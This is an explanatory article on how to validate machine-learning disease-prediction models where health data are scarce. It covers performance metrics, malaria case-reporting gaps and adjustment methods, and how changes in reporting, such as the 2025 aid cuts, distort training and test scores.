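# Validating machine-learning disease predictions where health data are scarce

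## What a disease-prediction claim says and how it is tested

A disease-prediction model is a rule, usually a computer program, that uses current information to estimate illness that nobody has yet confirmed. It might estimate how many dengue cases a district will report next month, or how likely a coughing child is to need a hospital bed within the week. For decades statisticians built such rules with regression, which fits a formula of a chosen form to past records. Machine learning adds more flexible methods, in which an algorithm learns much of the pattern's form from the records. Both kinds of model are now common. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a set of reporting rules for medical prediction models, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) estimate that thousands of models appear each year and cite at least 731 studies on covid-19 from the first twelve months of the pandemic.

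Much of this work concerns malaria, dengue, cholera, sepsis and childhood pneumonia in countries that record only some cases of illness. Prediction is attractive there because a health service with few staff has a lot to gain from knowing where to send them. The reported results tend to sound excellent. For example, the literature summary in *Multi-scenario evaluation of federated learning for privacy-preserving malaria prediction* (2026) includes accuracies of 93–97% for predicting malaria outbreaks in The Gambia and Kenya. Even when such figures are calculated correctly, a district health officer may not be able to judge from them whether to use the model.

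### A risk estimate for a patient

A patient-level model produces a probability for one person. A diagnostic model estimates whether a condition is present now, and a prognostic model estimates whether something will happen later.

*Prediction of hospitalisation in young children with pneumonia in Malawi* (Staunton, Makrooni and colleagues, 2026) describes a prognostic model for children aged 2 to 59 months who came to primary care centres in the north of the country. The inputs (also called predictors or features) included temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, weight for age, whether the chest wall drew in with each breath, and household details such as the type of stove. The team matched the inputs to the community health record system that Malawi's health ministry is introducing, so that health workers would not have to collect extra data.

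The outcome, meaning the event to predict, was hospital admission or death within seven days. Research assistants telephoned the children's guardians to find out. Only one child died, so in practice the model predicts admission.

The training data, from which the algorithm derives its rule, covered 2,053 children seen at nine centres in 2022 and 2023. The team tried several kinds of algorithm and kept a random forest, which builds many decision trees on random resamples of the children and combines their results. The test data, which must play no part in training, covered 456 children seen at two centres in 2016. The team trained on the later group because it was larger, though this order is unusual.

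Staunton and colleagues report an AUC of 0.87 on the test children, which means that a randomly chosen child who went into hospital had an 87% chance of a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen child who did not. The AUC was 0.95 on held-back portions of the training data. Existing pneumonia scores and the World Health Organization's severity criteria had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.66 on the same test children. The margin is wide, but the existing scores were at a disadvantage because they were designed to predict death among children already in hospital.

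### A forecast for a place

A case-count forecast predicts the number of cases in a place over a period, not whether an individual patient has or will get the disease. In *Tactical vs. strategic*, Fuad, Milki and Al Aziz (2026) forecast the monthly dengue counts that the national health directorate published for 11 districts of Bangladesh. Their inputs included earlier counts, rainfall, temperature, humidity, hours of sunshine, population density and the shares of the four dengue serotypes (variants of the virus). The lead time, which is the interval between issuing a forecast and the period it describes, ranged from one to six months.

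Fuad and colleagues trained their models on earlier months and tested them on data from September 2022 to December 2023. They compared the models with a baseline, a simple rule that a model must beat to be worth using. Their baseline was SARIMAX, a standard statistical method that extends each district's past counts and seasonal pattern. Baselines are often simpler, such as last year's seasonal average.

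Fuad and colleagues scored the forecasts on how many cases they were off by on average and on whether they warned of outbreaks. The second score requires a threshold, the case count above which a month qualifies as an outbreak. Some health authorities set official thresholds, but Fuad and colleagues used the 90th percentile of the training counts, which about one district-month in ten exceeded.

The two scores picked different winners. Pooled over all six lead times, SARIMAX missed by 1,621 cases on average, the worst of ten models, while a forecasting tool named Prophet missed by 1,241, the best. Yet one month ahead SARIMAX caught 82% of outbreak months and Prophet caught 13%. Five of the ten models caught none at all. Prophet's errors show why: its average shortfall was 1,240 cases, almost exactly its average miss, so nearly all of its error came from forecasting too low. A model that stays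 low through the quiet months and the epidemics alike can win on average error and hardly ever give a warning. (The thresholds differed between models, from 80 cases to 197, so the alert figures are less comparable than they look.)

Forecasting datasets also contain less independent information than their row counts suggest. The Bangladeshi panel held 891 district-months, but epidemics hit many districts at once, and the test window contained only two epidemics. Four months of 2023 accounted for 65% of the cases in that window. The Malawian test set was about half the size and contained 55 admissions, each of a different child.

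### One hundred patients

Suppose 100 children come to a clinic with a cough, six of them will be hospitalized within a week, and a model flags five as high risk.

| | Went into hospital | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the child | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Model did not flag the child | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Accuracy, the share of all children the model classified correctly, is 95%, or (3 + 92) of 100. Sensitivity, the share of real events the model flagged, is 50%, or 3 of 6. Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that were correct, is 60%, or 3 of 5.

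This model is 95% accurate but misses half the children who need a hospital bed, and a rule that never flagged anyone would be 94% accurate. Accuracy is less informative when the event is rarer. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence for Infectious Disease Surveillance, Diagnosis, and Prognosis* (Cheah, Vicente and Chan, 2025) gives the extreme example of a set of dengue scans that are 99% negative, where a program reaches 99% accuracy by labelling every patient negative. In the Malawian test group, predicting that no child would be admitted to hospital would have been right 88% of the time.

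Sensitivity alone misleads in the opposite direction. The same 2026 summary that lists the outbreak figures reports that the World Health Organization's protocols for sick children identify 87–100% of malaria cases but correctly rule out malaria in only 0–9% of the children who don't have it. Treating every child would give nearly the same result, and the protocols have led to heavy over-prescription of malaria drugs.

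PPV depends on how common the disease is. If the model in the table were used where one child in 100 needs a bed instead of six, and it still caught the same share of sick children and wrongly flagged the same share of the others, its PPV would drop from 60% to about 19%. About four in five of its alarms would then be false.

All these numbers depend on a cut-off, the predicted probability that somebody has decided is high enough to act on. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the cut-off should be chosen on medical grounds. Acting at a 10% risk, for instance, means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one.

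AUC needs no cut-off because it measures only how well the predictions rank patients by risk, which statisticians call discrimination. The six children who went into hospital and the 94 who did not can be paired in 564 ways. If the child who went into hospital has the higher predicted risk in 508 of those pairs, the AUC is 0.90. Random guessing gives about 0.5. AUC does not measure whether the probabilities themselves are accurate. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although every patient would appear to be at low risk.

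Predictions therefore need to be calibrated, meaning that the predicted probabilities match the frequencies observed later. If a model gives each of 50 children a 20% risk of hospital admission, about ten should be admitted. In Malawi, a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to an observed risk of about 42%, and a predicted 10% to about 6%. Researchers can often correct such gaps by recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities to the new setting without rebuilding the model.

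### Few records and partial reports

"Low-resource" can describe parts of rich countries, though it is usually a polite synonym for poor countries. A protocol for reviewing digital health tools, *User-centered design and related participatory approaches in digital health innovations* (2026), defines a low-resource setting by its limits in infrastructure, health workers, money, connectivity and the like, and includes some areas within rich countries. *Social resource as a critical and overlooked factor for patient safety* (2025) likewise considers it an advantage that the term allows for variation within a country.

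The data system is the resource that matters most for prediction. It is low-resource when it has few records, few laboratories to confirm a diagnosis, incomplete reporting, and few staff to maintain software. A hospital in the capital may keep complete electronic records while a health post in the same country sends in a paper tally three weeks late. Good results on the hospital's data don't show that a model works on the health post's data.

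Most case-count forecasts learn from surveillance data, the counts of illness that health facilities and laboratories routinely report to the authorities. In more than 75 low- and middle-income countries, those counts go into DHIS2, an open-source health information system that covers about 3.2 billion people, according to DHIS2's *Press* page. Three measures indicate how reliable the counts are. The reporting rate is the share of expected facility reports that arrived. Ascertainment is the share of true cases that are counted, and it can be low even when every facility reports, because many sick people never reach a facility or get a test. The test positivity rate, the share of tests that are positive, helps distinguish a rise in disease from a rise in testing.

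### Four questions about a score

A claim of 95% accuracy is incomplete unless the reader knows what outcome the model predicts, what data it was tested on, what it was compared with and what decision it is meant to inform. Testing the claim means checking whether the recorded outcomes are correct, whether the test is independent of the model's development, whether the predicted probabilities match how often the disease occurs, and whether the model helps people make that decision.

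Recorded outcomes are imperfect measures of illness. Staunton and colleagues acknowledge that hospital admission depends on the health system, the health worker and the family as well as on the child's illness, so a model trained on admissions may partly learn those other influences. Case counts have the same problem on a larger scale. *Spatio-temporal modelling and prediction of malaria incidence in Mozambique using climatic indicators* (2025) reports a model that accounted for about 95% of the variation in malaria in 2014 and 2017 but only about 35% in 2015 and 2016. The researchers blame data quality, including many missing records in those last two years. That seems more likely than the link between climate and malaria disappearing for two years and then returning, although the scores alone don't establish the cause.

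Validation methods differ in how independent the test data are from the data used to build the model. Internal validation tests a model on held-back or resampled data from the same source as its training data. External validation tests the unchanged model on another place, period or population. Prospective evaluation is stricter in another way because it scores only predictions issued before anyone knew the outcome. Geffroy, Bogado Machuca and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in mosquito-borne disease surveillance using machine learning*, reviewed 81 studies and found no external validation in any of them; 23% described no validation or left it unclear.

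Even a careful split can fail through data leakage, in which information from the test data, or from the future, reaches the model during training. The Bangladeshi study has a small example. Serotype shares were available only by year, and Fuad and colleagues assigned each year's figure to all of its months, so a forecast issued in March could use samples collected later that year, which no health officer would have had at the time. This seems to have helped the models little, since removing the serotype inputs left one model's errors almost unchanged and reduced another's.

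A forecast's probabilities matter because people plan around them. One of the Bangladeshi models, a neural network, gave each forecast a range that should have contained the true count 80% of the time. The range contained it for 17–24% of forecasts in normal months and for none in outbreak months, whatever the lead time. A hospital that stocked enough for the top of the range would have run short in every outbreak month.

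Van Calster and colleagues stress that good discrimination and calibration do not establish whether a model helps anyone make a decision. To test that, the decision has to be specified first. In *Predicting referral need for febrile children in low-resource community settings* (2026), the decision was whether to refer a feverish child, and the researchers compared their models with the World Health Organization's list of danger signs. Across seven sites in South and Southeast Asia, every model outperformed the list. But only those that added a pulse oximeter, a clip that reads blood oxygen through the skin, or a biomarker test could adequately rule out impending critical illness. The researchers judged both additions likely to be cost-effective, but a health service would still have to buy the devices and keep them working.

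## How an illness becomes a reported case

When a three-year-old has malaria, the illness enters the national count only if the family takes the child to a clinic in the reporting system, a health worker tests the child and records the result, and the clinic submits its totals on time. Cases drop out at each step. Cibulskis, Aregawi and colleagues (2011), in *Worldwide Incidence of Malaria in 2009*, estimated that the reports reaching health ministries in 99 countries covered about 8% of cases caused by *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite.

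### Getting to a clinic

Many people with malaria do not go to a public clinic. Cibulskis and colleagues estimated that 36% of the world's malaria cases went to public providers, 42% went to private providers, ranging from doctors to drug shops, and 22% sought no treatment. These shares come from household surveys in which interviewers ask whether any child under five had a fever in the past two weeks and where the family went for help. Analysts apply the shares to malaria cases at all ages, although the surveys cover only young children's fevers.

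Private care affects the case count because many private providers don't report. *From test result to surveillance record* (Elmi, 2026) reviews how malaria test results move through African data systems. In Senegal, only 15.3% of private facilities used the national reporting system, compared with 92.7% of public ones.

Distance and fees also keep people from going to health centers. Evans, Ihantamalala and colleagues (2023), in *Applying a zero-corrected, gravity model estimator reduces bias due to heterogeneity*, studied Ifanadiana, a rural district in southeastern Madagascar where more than 70% of people live over an hour's travel from a primary health center. When a health program removed patient fees in part of the district, use of the centers there rose by 65% and stayed up. Removing fees can therefore increase the number of recorded malaria cases even when the amount of malaria stays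 the same.

### Getting a test

If the family did reach a public clinic in 2009, the child would probably not have been tested for malaria. In the nine African countries whose case reports Cibulskis and colleagues considered good enough to use, clinics recorded about 87 million suspected cases and tested 34% of them. Health workers treated the rest as malaria based on their symptoms, and the records list them as presumed or unconfirmed cases. In almost every country, fewer than half of the tests were positive, so the presumed cases must have included many fevers with other causes.

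Rapid tests, which need only a drop of blood and no laboratory, have since changed this in many places. *Improvements in malaria surveillance through the electronic Integrated Disease Surveillance and Response* (Joseph, Mkali and colleagues, 2022) shows that in weekly reports from mainland Tanzania, presumed cases fell from about 30% of all malaria cases before 2016 to 0.8% in 2021. A switch to testing makes old and new counts hard to compare. A test can also give a wrong result, and careful reporting cannot correct that error in diagnosis.

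Clinics need to report how many people they tested as well as how many were positive. Without the first number, nobody can calculate the test positivity rate or tell whether a rise in cases reflects an outbreak or a large delivery of test kits. The rate also depends on whom the clinic chooses to test. Elmi notes that a facility testing every feverish patient will report a lower rate than one testing only the patients who look most like malaria cases, even if transmission is the same around both.

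### Getting into the register

A rapid test shows its result as a line on a plastic cassette. If the health worker doesn't write the result down soon afterwards, it may be impossible to check later. *Producing routine malaria data* lists three registers used in Kenyan clinics, one for outpatients under five, one for older outpatients and one for the laboratory. Each feeds a different monthly summary form. One child's infection can therefore be recorded in two registers, and the totals may not agree.

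*Assessing the quality of data for selected reproductive health indicators* (Huda, Mahmud and colleagues, 2024) compared a year of monthly figures that clinics in Bangladesh had entered online with the figures in their paper registers. The data covered births, contraception and maternal complications. In the facilities that use DHIS2, 86% of the entered values were within 10% of the register, 11% were too high and 3% were too low, so mistakes at this step can add cases as well as lose them. Many of the staff responsible had no specific training in data entry, and some small clinics had no laptop or internet connection. Although the study covered reproductive health, malaria figures in other countries pass through much the same sequence of register, monthly form and data entry. In the Ugandan district of Kayunga, according to Elmi, training combined with a quality-improvement program made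 malaria reports much more complete but had little effect on their accuracy.

Copying errors can also cluster in time. *Improving the Quality and Use of Malaria Surveillance Data* compares malaria counts in Mozambique's national health information system with counts from the same facilities in a newer malaria database. From February to July 2021, the two agreed for 92% of monthly records. But in April they agreed at only 59 of 93 facilities, and on average the newer database held 71.5% of a facility's cases. Anyone using only the newer database would have seen a sharp dip in malaria that month.

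### The reporting rate and its limits

The clinic then has to send its totals. Health ministries track this step with the reporting rate, which has improved a lot. Senegal's rose from 84.5% in 2014 to 97.5% in 2017. Yet only 15.3% of Senegal's private facilities used the system. The rate can still be high, presumably because facilities that never joined aren't expected to report and so don't count as missing.

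Facilities can also submit reports with values missing. Huda and colleagues found that Bangladeshi facilities using DHIS2 submitted 98% of their monthly reports but left 35% of the values in them blank. Sub-district hospitals submitted every report but left half the values blank.

The list of expected reports may be out of date. When the Bangladeshi team visited 48 facilities from the government's registry, it found that four had closed permanently. A ministry that still expects reports from such clinics will calculate a reporting rate that is too low.

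The reporting rate also gives a health post and a hospital the same weight. Suppose a district has three health posts that see 200 malaria cases each and a hospital that sees 600. If the hospital fails to report, the reporting rate is 75%, but half the cases are missing.

Ministries need a cut-off for deciding which data to use, and Uganda's is a reporting rate of 80%. *Evaluation of malaria outbreak detection methods, Uganda, 2022* compares ways of setting outbreak thresholds and applies this cut-off to five years of weekly data. It covers only 16 of the country's 146 districts, because most of the others under-reported. Selecting districts this way gives cleaner data, but districts that report well may not be typical of the places that most need outbreak warnings.

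### Blanks and zeros

A zero means that a clinic counted its malaria cases and found none. A blank could mean the same thing, or it could mean that the clinic had no tests that month, that nobody added up the register, or that the clinic never submitted the form.

The difference between zero cases and a missing report affects even a simple average. For example, a clinic's entries for four months might be 12, 0, blank and 8. The average is 5 cases a month if an analyst counts the blank as zero, and 6.7 if the analyst leaves it out. If the analyst assumes that the zero was also a missing report and leaves out both, the average is 10.

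Reporting software sometimes turns missing values into zeros without anyone noticing. Bangladesh's family planning directorate runs its own reporting system alongside DHIS2, and that system stores a zero for every blank. All 10,848 values that Huda and colleagues extracted from it therefore counted as present, giving a completeness of 100%, although the database can't be used to distinguish reported zeros from blanks.

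An analyst who knows the area can sometimes guess whether a zero means no cases or missing data. *Evaluating indoor residual spraying in Côte d'Ivoire* examines whether spraying houses with insecticide reduced malaria. Sakassou, the unsprayed comparison district, had two consecutive months with no malaria cases in DHIS2. Monthly incidence in the study otherwise ranged from about 15 to 100 cases per 1,000 people, so the researchers concluded that the zeros were missing data and replaced them with statistical estimates. Leaving the zeros in would have made the unsprayed district look healthier and the spraying less effective. The judgment was easy because malaria is so common there. In a district close to eliminating malaria, two months without a case would be unremarkable, so false zeros would be much harder to spot.

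### Arriving on time

Late reports differ from missing ones because an analyst looking back a year later will find them in the database and may not know they were late. *Surveillance to achieve malaria elimination in eastern Myanmar* describes a network of 1,250 village malaria posts that sent in more than 371,000 weekly reports between 2014 and 2021. Only 632 reports never arrived, but about 17% of those with a recorded entry date came in late. The late share fell from 30.2% in 2014 to 12.5% in 2016, and late reporting then rose by half in 2021, when the military coup disrupted the usual reporting routes.

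Tanzania runs two reporting systems side by side, and comparing them can show what is lost when reporting is faster. Under the monthly system, clinics fill in a paper form and the district office types it into DHIS2, with a deadline of the 15th of the following month. Under the weekly system, a health worker enters a few numbers through a menu on any mobile phone by 3:30 p.m. on Monday for the week that ended on Sunday.

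Joseph and colleagues compared weekly and monthly reports from the same facilities. In 2020, 75% of weekly reports met the deadline and 90.2% arrived eventually, while 98.9% of monthly reports arrived. Malaria incidence for the year was 87.0 cases per 1,000 people according to the weekly data, 17.5% lower than the 105.4 in the monthly data. In 2021, when 86.9% of weekly reports were on time, the difference was 12.4%. The weekly and monthly figures were nearly the same in districts with very little malaria. Elsewhere the weekly figures, which a health officer would want for an outbreak warning, were clearly too low.

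### Working back to the number of illnesses

Analysts who know the size of each loss can correct for it. The World Health Organization (WHO) does this for its yearly *World Malaria Report*, using a method that follows Cibulskis and colleagues. Malaria analysts label the stages N1, N2 and N3. Ahadi Analytics, for example, uses the N1 label in its online coding guide to the first stage.

N1 deals with missing tests. It adds to the confirmed cases the number of presumed cases that would have tested positive:

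N1 = confirmed + (presumed × test positivity)

N2 deals with missing reports:

N2 = N1 ÷ reporting rate

N3 deals with people who went elsewhere or stayed at home. In its simplest form:

N3 = N2 ÷ share of people with fever who use public care

Suppose a district reports 800 confirmed and 200 presumed cases. Half of its tests are positive, 75% of the expected reports arrived, and 60% of people with a fever use public clinics.

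| Estimate | Calculation | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | as reported | 800 |
| N1 | 800 + (200 × 0.5) | 900 |
| N2 | 900 ÷ 0.75 | 1,200 |
| N3 | 1,200 ÷ 0.60 | 2,000 |

Of the estimated 2,000 cases, 800 are in the confirmed count. Counting only these, ascertainment is 40%. Another 100 reached a reporting clinic but weren't tested, and 300 went to public clinics whose reports are missing. The largest group of missed cases, the remaining 800, never came to a public clinic, so they don't appear in clinic records.

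The figure of 2,000 is right if the 40% who didn't use public care had malaria as often as those who did. That is a fair guess for people who went to a private doctor or a pharmacy, but it is more doubtful for people who sought no care, since their illnesses may have been milder. Cibulskis and colleagues therefore calculated an upper limit, which assumes that untreated fevers were as likely to be malaria as treated ones, and a lower limit, which assumes that none of them was malaria. Their estimate is the average of the two, which amounts to counting each untreated fever at half weight.

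WHO still gives the same half weight to people who sought no care, according to a description of its method updated in March 2025 and hosted by the Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics (PCBS). In the example, N3 is 2,000 only if all of the remaining 40% used private care. It is 1,800 if half of them did and half sought no care, and 1,600 if none of them sought care.

Details like this are easy to lose when a formula is copied from one article to another. Danwang, Khalil and colleagues (2021), in *Fine scale analysis of malaria incidence in under-5*, applied the method to health districts in Cameroon and cited Cibulskis and colleagues for it. But their article prints the estimate as the sum of the two limits, so following the printed formula would give double the intended number of cases. Anyone using adjusted counts to train or test a model should find out which version of the formula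 produced them.

### Where the adjustment goes wrong

Each division in the method applies what is known about some people to others for whom that information is missing. N1 depends on untested patients being as likely to have malaria as tested ones. If health workers save tests for the patients most likely to have malaria, test positivity will exceed the share of untested patients who have the disease, and N1 will be too large.

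N2 works if the facilities that didn't report resemble the ones that did. In the hypothetical district whose hospital stopped reporting, N2 would raise the 600 reported cases to 800, but the true number was 1,200. Closed clinics can make N2 too high. Their patients may already be counted at a neighboring clinic, and dividing by a reporting rate that still includes the closed clinic among those expected to report counts them again.

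Tanzania's weekly and monthly systems allow a rough check on real data. Dividing the weekly incidence for 2020 by the weekly reporting rate raises it from 87.0 to 96.5 cases per 1,000, while the monthly incidence divided by its own reporting rate is 106.6. The correction closes about half of the gap for 2020 and about two-fifths for 2021. Either the missing weekly reports came from busier clinics or busier weeks than average, or some of the submitted reports left out cases. In either case, N2 would have been too low.

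The reporting rate is also uncertain. Cibulskis and colleagues allowed for this by treating every value between 50% and 80% as equally likely for a country whose reporting rate fell in that range. In the example, this range would put N2 between 1,125 and 1,800 and N3 between 1,875 and 3,000, before accounting for uncertainty in the surveys.

N3 works if families in the place and year in question still seek care as they did when surveyed. Surveys are years apart and usually give one figure for a whole region. In the area of Madagascar where care became free, using an older survey would have made N3 too large, because the clinics' count already included more of the sick.

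Guinea's malaria program faced this problem in 2023, when it had to decide which districts should get better bed nets, preventive drugs and vaccines. *Subnational tailoring of malaria interventions to prioritize the malaria response in Guinea* (Diallo, Diallo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team calculated every stage of the adjustment for 33 districts. The first two stages made little difference, because most clinics tested and reported well. The care-seeking adjustment had a much larger effect, since only 39.6% to 69.4% of feverish children, depending on the region, had gone to public care. Correcting for that lifted 16 districts above 300 cases per 1,000 people a year. Only two districts had been above that level in the raw data.

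The program stopped at N2 because it doubted that the regional survey figures were accurate or applied to single districts, and its experts thought the N2 maps better matched the malaria patterns they knew. This choice is defensible, but if the survey figures were even roughly right, N2 understates malaria most in the regions where people use public clinics least. The team also made one exception to the calculated risk groups, moving the district of N'zérékoré to the highest group because its routine data were known to be poor.

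New surveys would help with such decisions, but they are becoming scarcer. WHO reported in December 2025 that cuts in foreign aid had weakened routine surveillance and forced countries to cancel or postpone most planned malaria surveys. As a result, N3 will increasingly depend on answers from old surveys.

The method also fails for a community that reports no cases, since zero divided by anything is still zero. This matters a lot for a village's monthly count but hardly at all for a country's annual count.

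### ZERO-G: adjusting village by village

Evans and colleagues built a method for that smaller scale, the zero-corrected gravity model (ZERO-G), and tried it in Ifanadiana. The district has about 183,000 people in 195 communities of roughly a thousand each, served by 21 health centers. The official system totals cases by health center and so doesn't show where patients live. The team therefore photographed the handwritten registers for 2016 to 2021 and matched each patient to a community by hand.

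The first step estimates how easily people in each community can get care each month, using the number of visits they make for anything except malaria. If a community makes few visits for coughs, injuries and diarrhea, its malaria patients probably stay at home too. A statistical model explains the visits by how strongly each health center attracts patients. A center attracts them more strongly if it has more staff, offers more services or charges no fees. Like gravity, the attraction weakens with distance, and it also weakens when more people compete for the center's services. The sum of the attractions of all the centers gives the community's access to care.

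The second step corrects false zeros. The registers contained no malaria cases in 28.4% of community-months. The researchers fitted a regression to predict the probability of a zero from the time of year and the community's access to care. If that probability was below 50%, they treated a recorded zero as an error and replaced it with an estimate from nearby places and similar months. They replaced between 6% and 10% of the values, depending on the age group.

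In a remote community with poor access, the regression predicts zeros, so a zero there usually stays in the data and remains zero after every later adjustment. Some of the people the health system reaches least may therefore still be missing from the adjusted data.

The third step converts access into a sampling intensity, the share of malaria cases that the health centers are likely to see. The researchers set this share to 100% for 19 communities whose residents averaged more than one visit a year. For the others, a search algorithm looked for a conversion that would remove the links between malaria and both distance and fees without producing implausibly high case counts. Ten recorded cases in a community with a sampling intensity of 25% are then adjusted to about 40.

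After adjustment, Evans and colleagues estimated that the health centers recorded 26.5% of symptomatic malaria cases in the district, ranging from 24.2% in 2016 to 31.6% in 2017. This estimate depends on the 19 high-access communities, so the real share is lower if the health centers missed cases there too.

The adjustment also nearly removed the tendency for communities farther from a health center to have less recorded malaria. The correlation between distance and recorded malaria went from −0.617 in the raw data to −0.060 in the adjusted data. This is weak evidence that the method works, because the algorithm was designed to remove that link. If remote villages really did have more or less malaria, the method would tend to hide the difference.

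Better evidence comes from a 2021 household survey that the algorithm never used. The survey team tested children under 15 across the district for malaria, and the researchers converted the share infected into an expected rate of illness. The raw case counts had a correlation of −0.141 with the survey-based rates, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. After adjustment the correlation was 0.316, which is statistically significant. When communities were ranked by malaria rate, the adjusted data put 43 of 104 in the correct quarter and the raw data put 18. Random guessing would have got about 26, so on this measure the raw counts were worse than chance for deciding which villages to help first.

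A correlation of 0.316 is still modest, perhaps partly because the survey tested children only once and needed its own conversion from infection to illness. When the researchers used only children who had symptoms as well as a positive test, the correlation after adjustment was 0.188 and no longer significant. They had only one such survey, so they could check the geography of malaria this way but not its changes over time.

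The method was also tested on 99 simulated districts where the true number of cases was known. The typical error fell by about 31%, and the correlation with the true numbers rose from 0.426 to 0.657. This test favored the method because the simulated patients chose whether to seek care based on distance and available services, much as the method assumes real patients do.

ZERO-G suits common diseases that clinics report regularly, such as malaria, pneumonia and diarrhea. Evans and colleagues advise against using it for rare diseases or for new epidemics, when frightened people change how they seek care from week to week. The method also requires data on which community each patient came from, and in Ifanadiana that meant reading six years of handwritten registers.

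## How reporting gaps distort training and test scores

Most case-count forecasts learn from reported cases, and researchers then score them against later reports from the same system. What the score reveals about the disease depends on ascertainment, because

reported cases = true cases × ascertainment

The growth factor of reported cases is the product of those of true cases and ascertainment, the share of true cases that get reported. If ascertainment stays constant, reports rise and fall in proportion to true cases. A district that records 40% of its malaria cases every month undercounts them but still shows the right trend. A forecast of a 30% rise in its reports is then equally accurate for true cases, and a threshold at the 90th percentile of past counts flags the same months as it would with complete reporting.

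Under-reporting does some harm even when it is constant. Small counts fluctuate more by chance, so a real rise takes longer to detect. Some epidemic models also estimate how many people remain susceptible, and that estimate will be wrong if only 40% of past infections are counted.

### When ascertainment changes

Suppose a district has 1,000 malaria cases every month, and the share recorded rises from 50% to 80% because the ministry ends clinic fees and delivers more test kits.

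| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ascertainment | 50% | 80% |
| Reported cases | 500 | 800 |

Suppose an area has 1,000 malaria cases both before and after a delivery of test kits, but the delivery raises the number reported from 500 to 800. A model that has learned from earlier deliveries that counts jump when kits arrive forecasts 800 and gets a perfect score. Another model correctly predicts no change in malaria, forecasts 500, and misses by 300 cases. If a bed-net campaign had cut true cases to 625 at the same time, reports would have stayed at 500, and the campaign would appear to have had no effect despite preventing more than a third of cases.

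A model can learn reporting behavior from ordinary inputs such as rainfall, even without data on test kits. In many places, the rains bring mosquitoes and also flood the roads. If malaria cases double in the rainy season but the share of patients who can reach a clinic halves, reports stay flat, and a model trained on them learns that rain has little effect on malaria. Testing on a held-out final year doesn't expose the mistake, because the roads flood that year too. Strikes and stock-outs are less regular, so they are more likely to appear as forecast errors unrelated to the disease.

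### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

Changes in funding can abruptly affect how many cases are found and recorded. In January 2025 the US government froze foreign aid, including PEPFAR, its program for HIV treatment and prevention abroad. *Millions Lost Access to PEPFAR-Supported HIV Drugs*, a blog post from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, used data that the government had not yet officially released to report a combined drop of 3.7 million people on treatment in 31 countries, 2.9 million of them in South Africa. The think tank later added a note that the data probably suffered from reporting errors and underreporting.

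Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues (*The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze*, 2026) sorted the same program's facilities by how regularly they had reported. This was the best available way to tell lost patients from missing reports, because the data don't distinguish zeros from missing values.

| People on HIV treatment, millions | Oct–Dec 2024 | Jan–Mar 2025 | Jul–Sep 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
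| All facilities | 19.0 | 15.5 | 20.1 |
| Facilities that reported every quarter | 15.6 | 15.3 | 15.7 |
| Facilities that reported intermittently | 3.3 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

Facilities that report intermittently account for about 3.1 million of the 3.5 million people who disappeared from the total in early 2025. South Africa has 60% of these facilities, and Honermann and colleagues note that the country reports some results once a year instead of every quarter. A forecasting model trained on the top row would fit a collapse in treatment and a recovery within months.

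The cuts also reduced HIV testing and diagnosis. At facilities that reported throughout, tests fell by 6% and new diagnoses by 13% between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. Fewer diagnoses don't necessarily mean fewer infections, and these facilities are not a representative sample of all clinics. The facilities that stopped reporting in 2025 had been treating about 442,000 people, and the data don't show what happened to those patients. Official figures cover only the last quarter of the fiscal year. According to KFF's *What We Know from the Latest PEPFAR Data*, the State Department attributed the gap to problems with reporting and implementation.

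For other diseases the evidence is thinner. DHIS2's *Now is the time to invest in locally-owned health data systems* (2025) describes an informal survey in which the software's developers found every national system still online. They also found disruptions, including places where tuberculosis data collection had stopped because it relied on staff paid by US projects. An earlier survey of 37 countries found disrupted data management and reporting in 69.7% of systems, but nine-tenths of its respondents were non-governmental bodies, whose separate systems were more exposed than those of the ministries.

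For *The perceived impacts of United States foreign development assistance reductions*, Tantum, Anderson and colleagues (2026) visited 34 health facilities in Zambia three to four months after the aid freeze. Workers described layoffs, diagnostic tests running out, and trouble using electronic records, any of which would reduce the share of cases that get recorded. *African leaders and regional institutions need to take the bull*, a commentary on the malaria cuts, reports critically low stocks of rapid tests in most African countries. Neither source measured how many malaria cases went unrecorded, so anyone who tests a model on 2025 data has to find out what happened to reporting in the places concerned.

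### Two sets of records in Côte d'Ivoire

A change in ascertainment is hard to prove from one set of records. In four districts of Côte d'Ivoire there are two. *Evaluating indoor residual spraying in Côte d’Ivoire* estimates how much malaria fell after teams sprayed houses in Nassian and Sakassou with insecticide in 2020. Dabakala and Béoumi, which had no spraying, served as controls. (The two months of false zeros mentioned earlier were in Béoumi, Sakassou's control district, and not in Sakassou itself.)

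One set of counts came from DHIS2. For the second set, the US President's Malaria Initiative collected the figures again from the clinics' handwritten registers because it had judged the routine data too poor for an evaluation. The researchers adjusted both sets in the same way for presumed cases, missing reports and care-seeking.

They then fitted the same type of model to each set, using data from the months before spraying. The model splits a district's malaria rate into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a part explained by other variables, such as malaria in the control district. It then forecast malaria for the year after spraying as if nobody had sprayed (the counterfactual). The estimated effect of spraying is the difference between that forecast and the recorded cases.

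| Information added to the district's own history | Registers, Nassian | Registers, Sakassou | DHIS2, Nassian | DHIS2, Sakassou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not significant | not significant | 30% | 36% |
| Malaria in the control district | 12% | 19% | 30% | 43% |
| Control district, weather, and measures of testing, reporting and access | 9%, not significant | 23% | not significant | not significant |

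In the analysis with control districts, using the DHIS2 data more than doubled the apparent benefit of spraying. The uncertainty ranges barely touch in Nassian (3–19% versus 19–38%) and don't overlap in Sakassou (10–27% versus 34–50%).

DHIS2 must have missed a larger share of the register cases after spraying than before, because a constant share would have canceled out when each source was compared with its expected cases. In Sakassou, the registers contained 81% of the cases the model expected without spraying, and DHIS2 contained 57%. Dividing 57 by 81 suggests that DHIS2 captured about 30% fewer of the register cases than it would have at its earlier rate. The same calculation for Nassian gives about 20%. The researchers found that the disagreement between the sources changed significantly with spraying, but they did not establish why.

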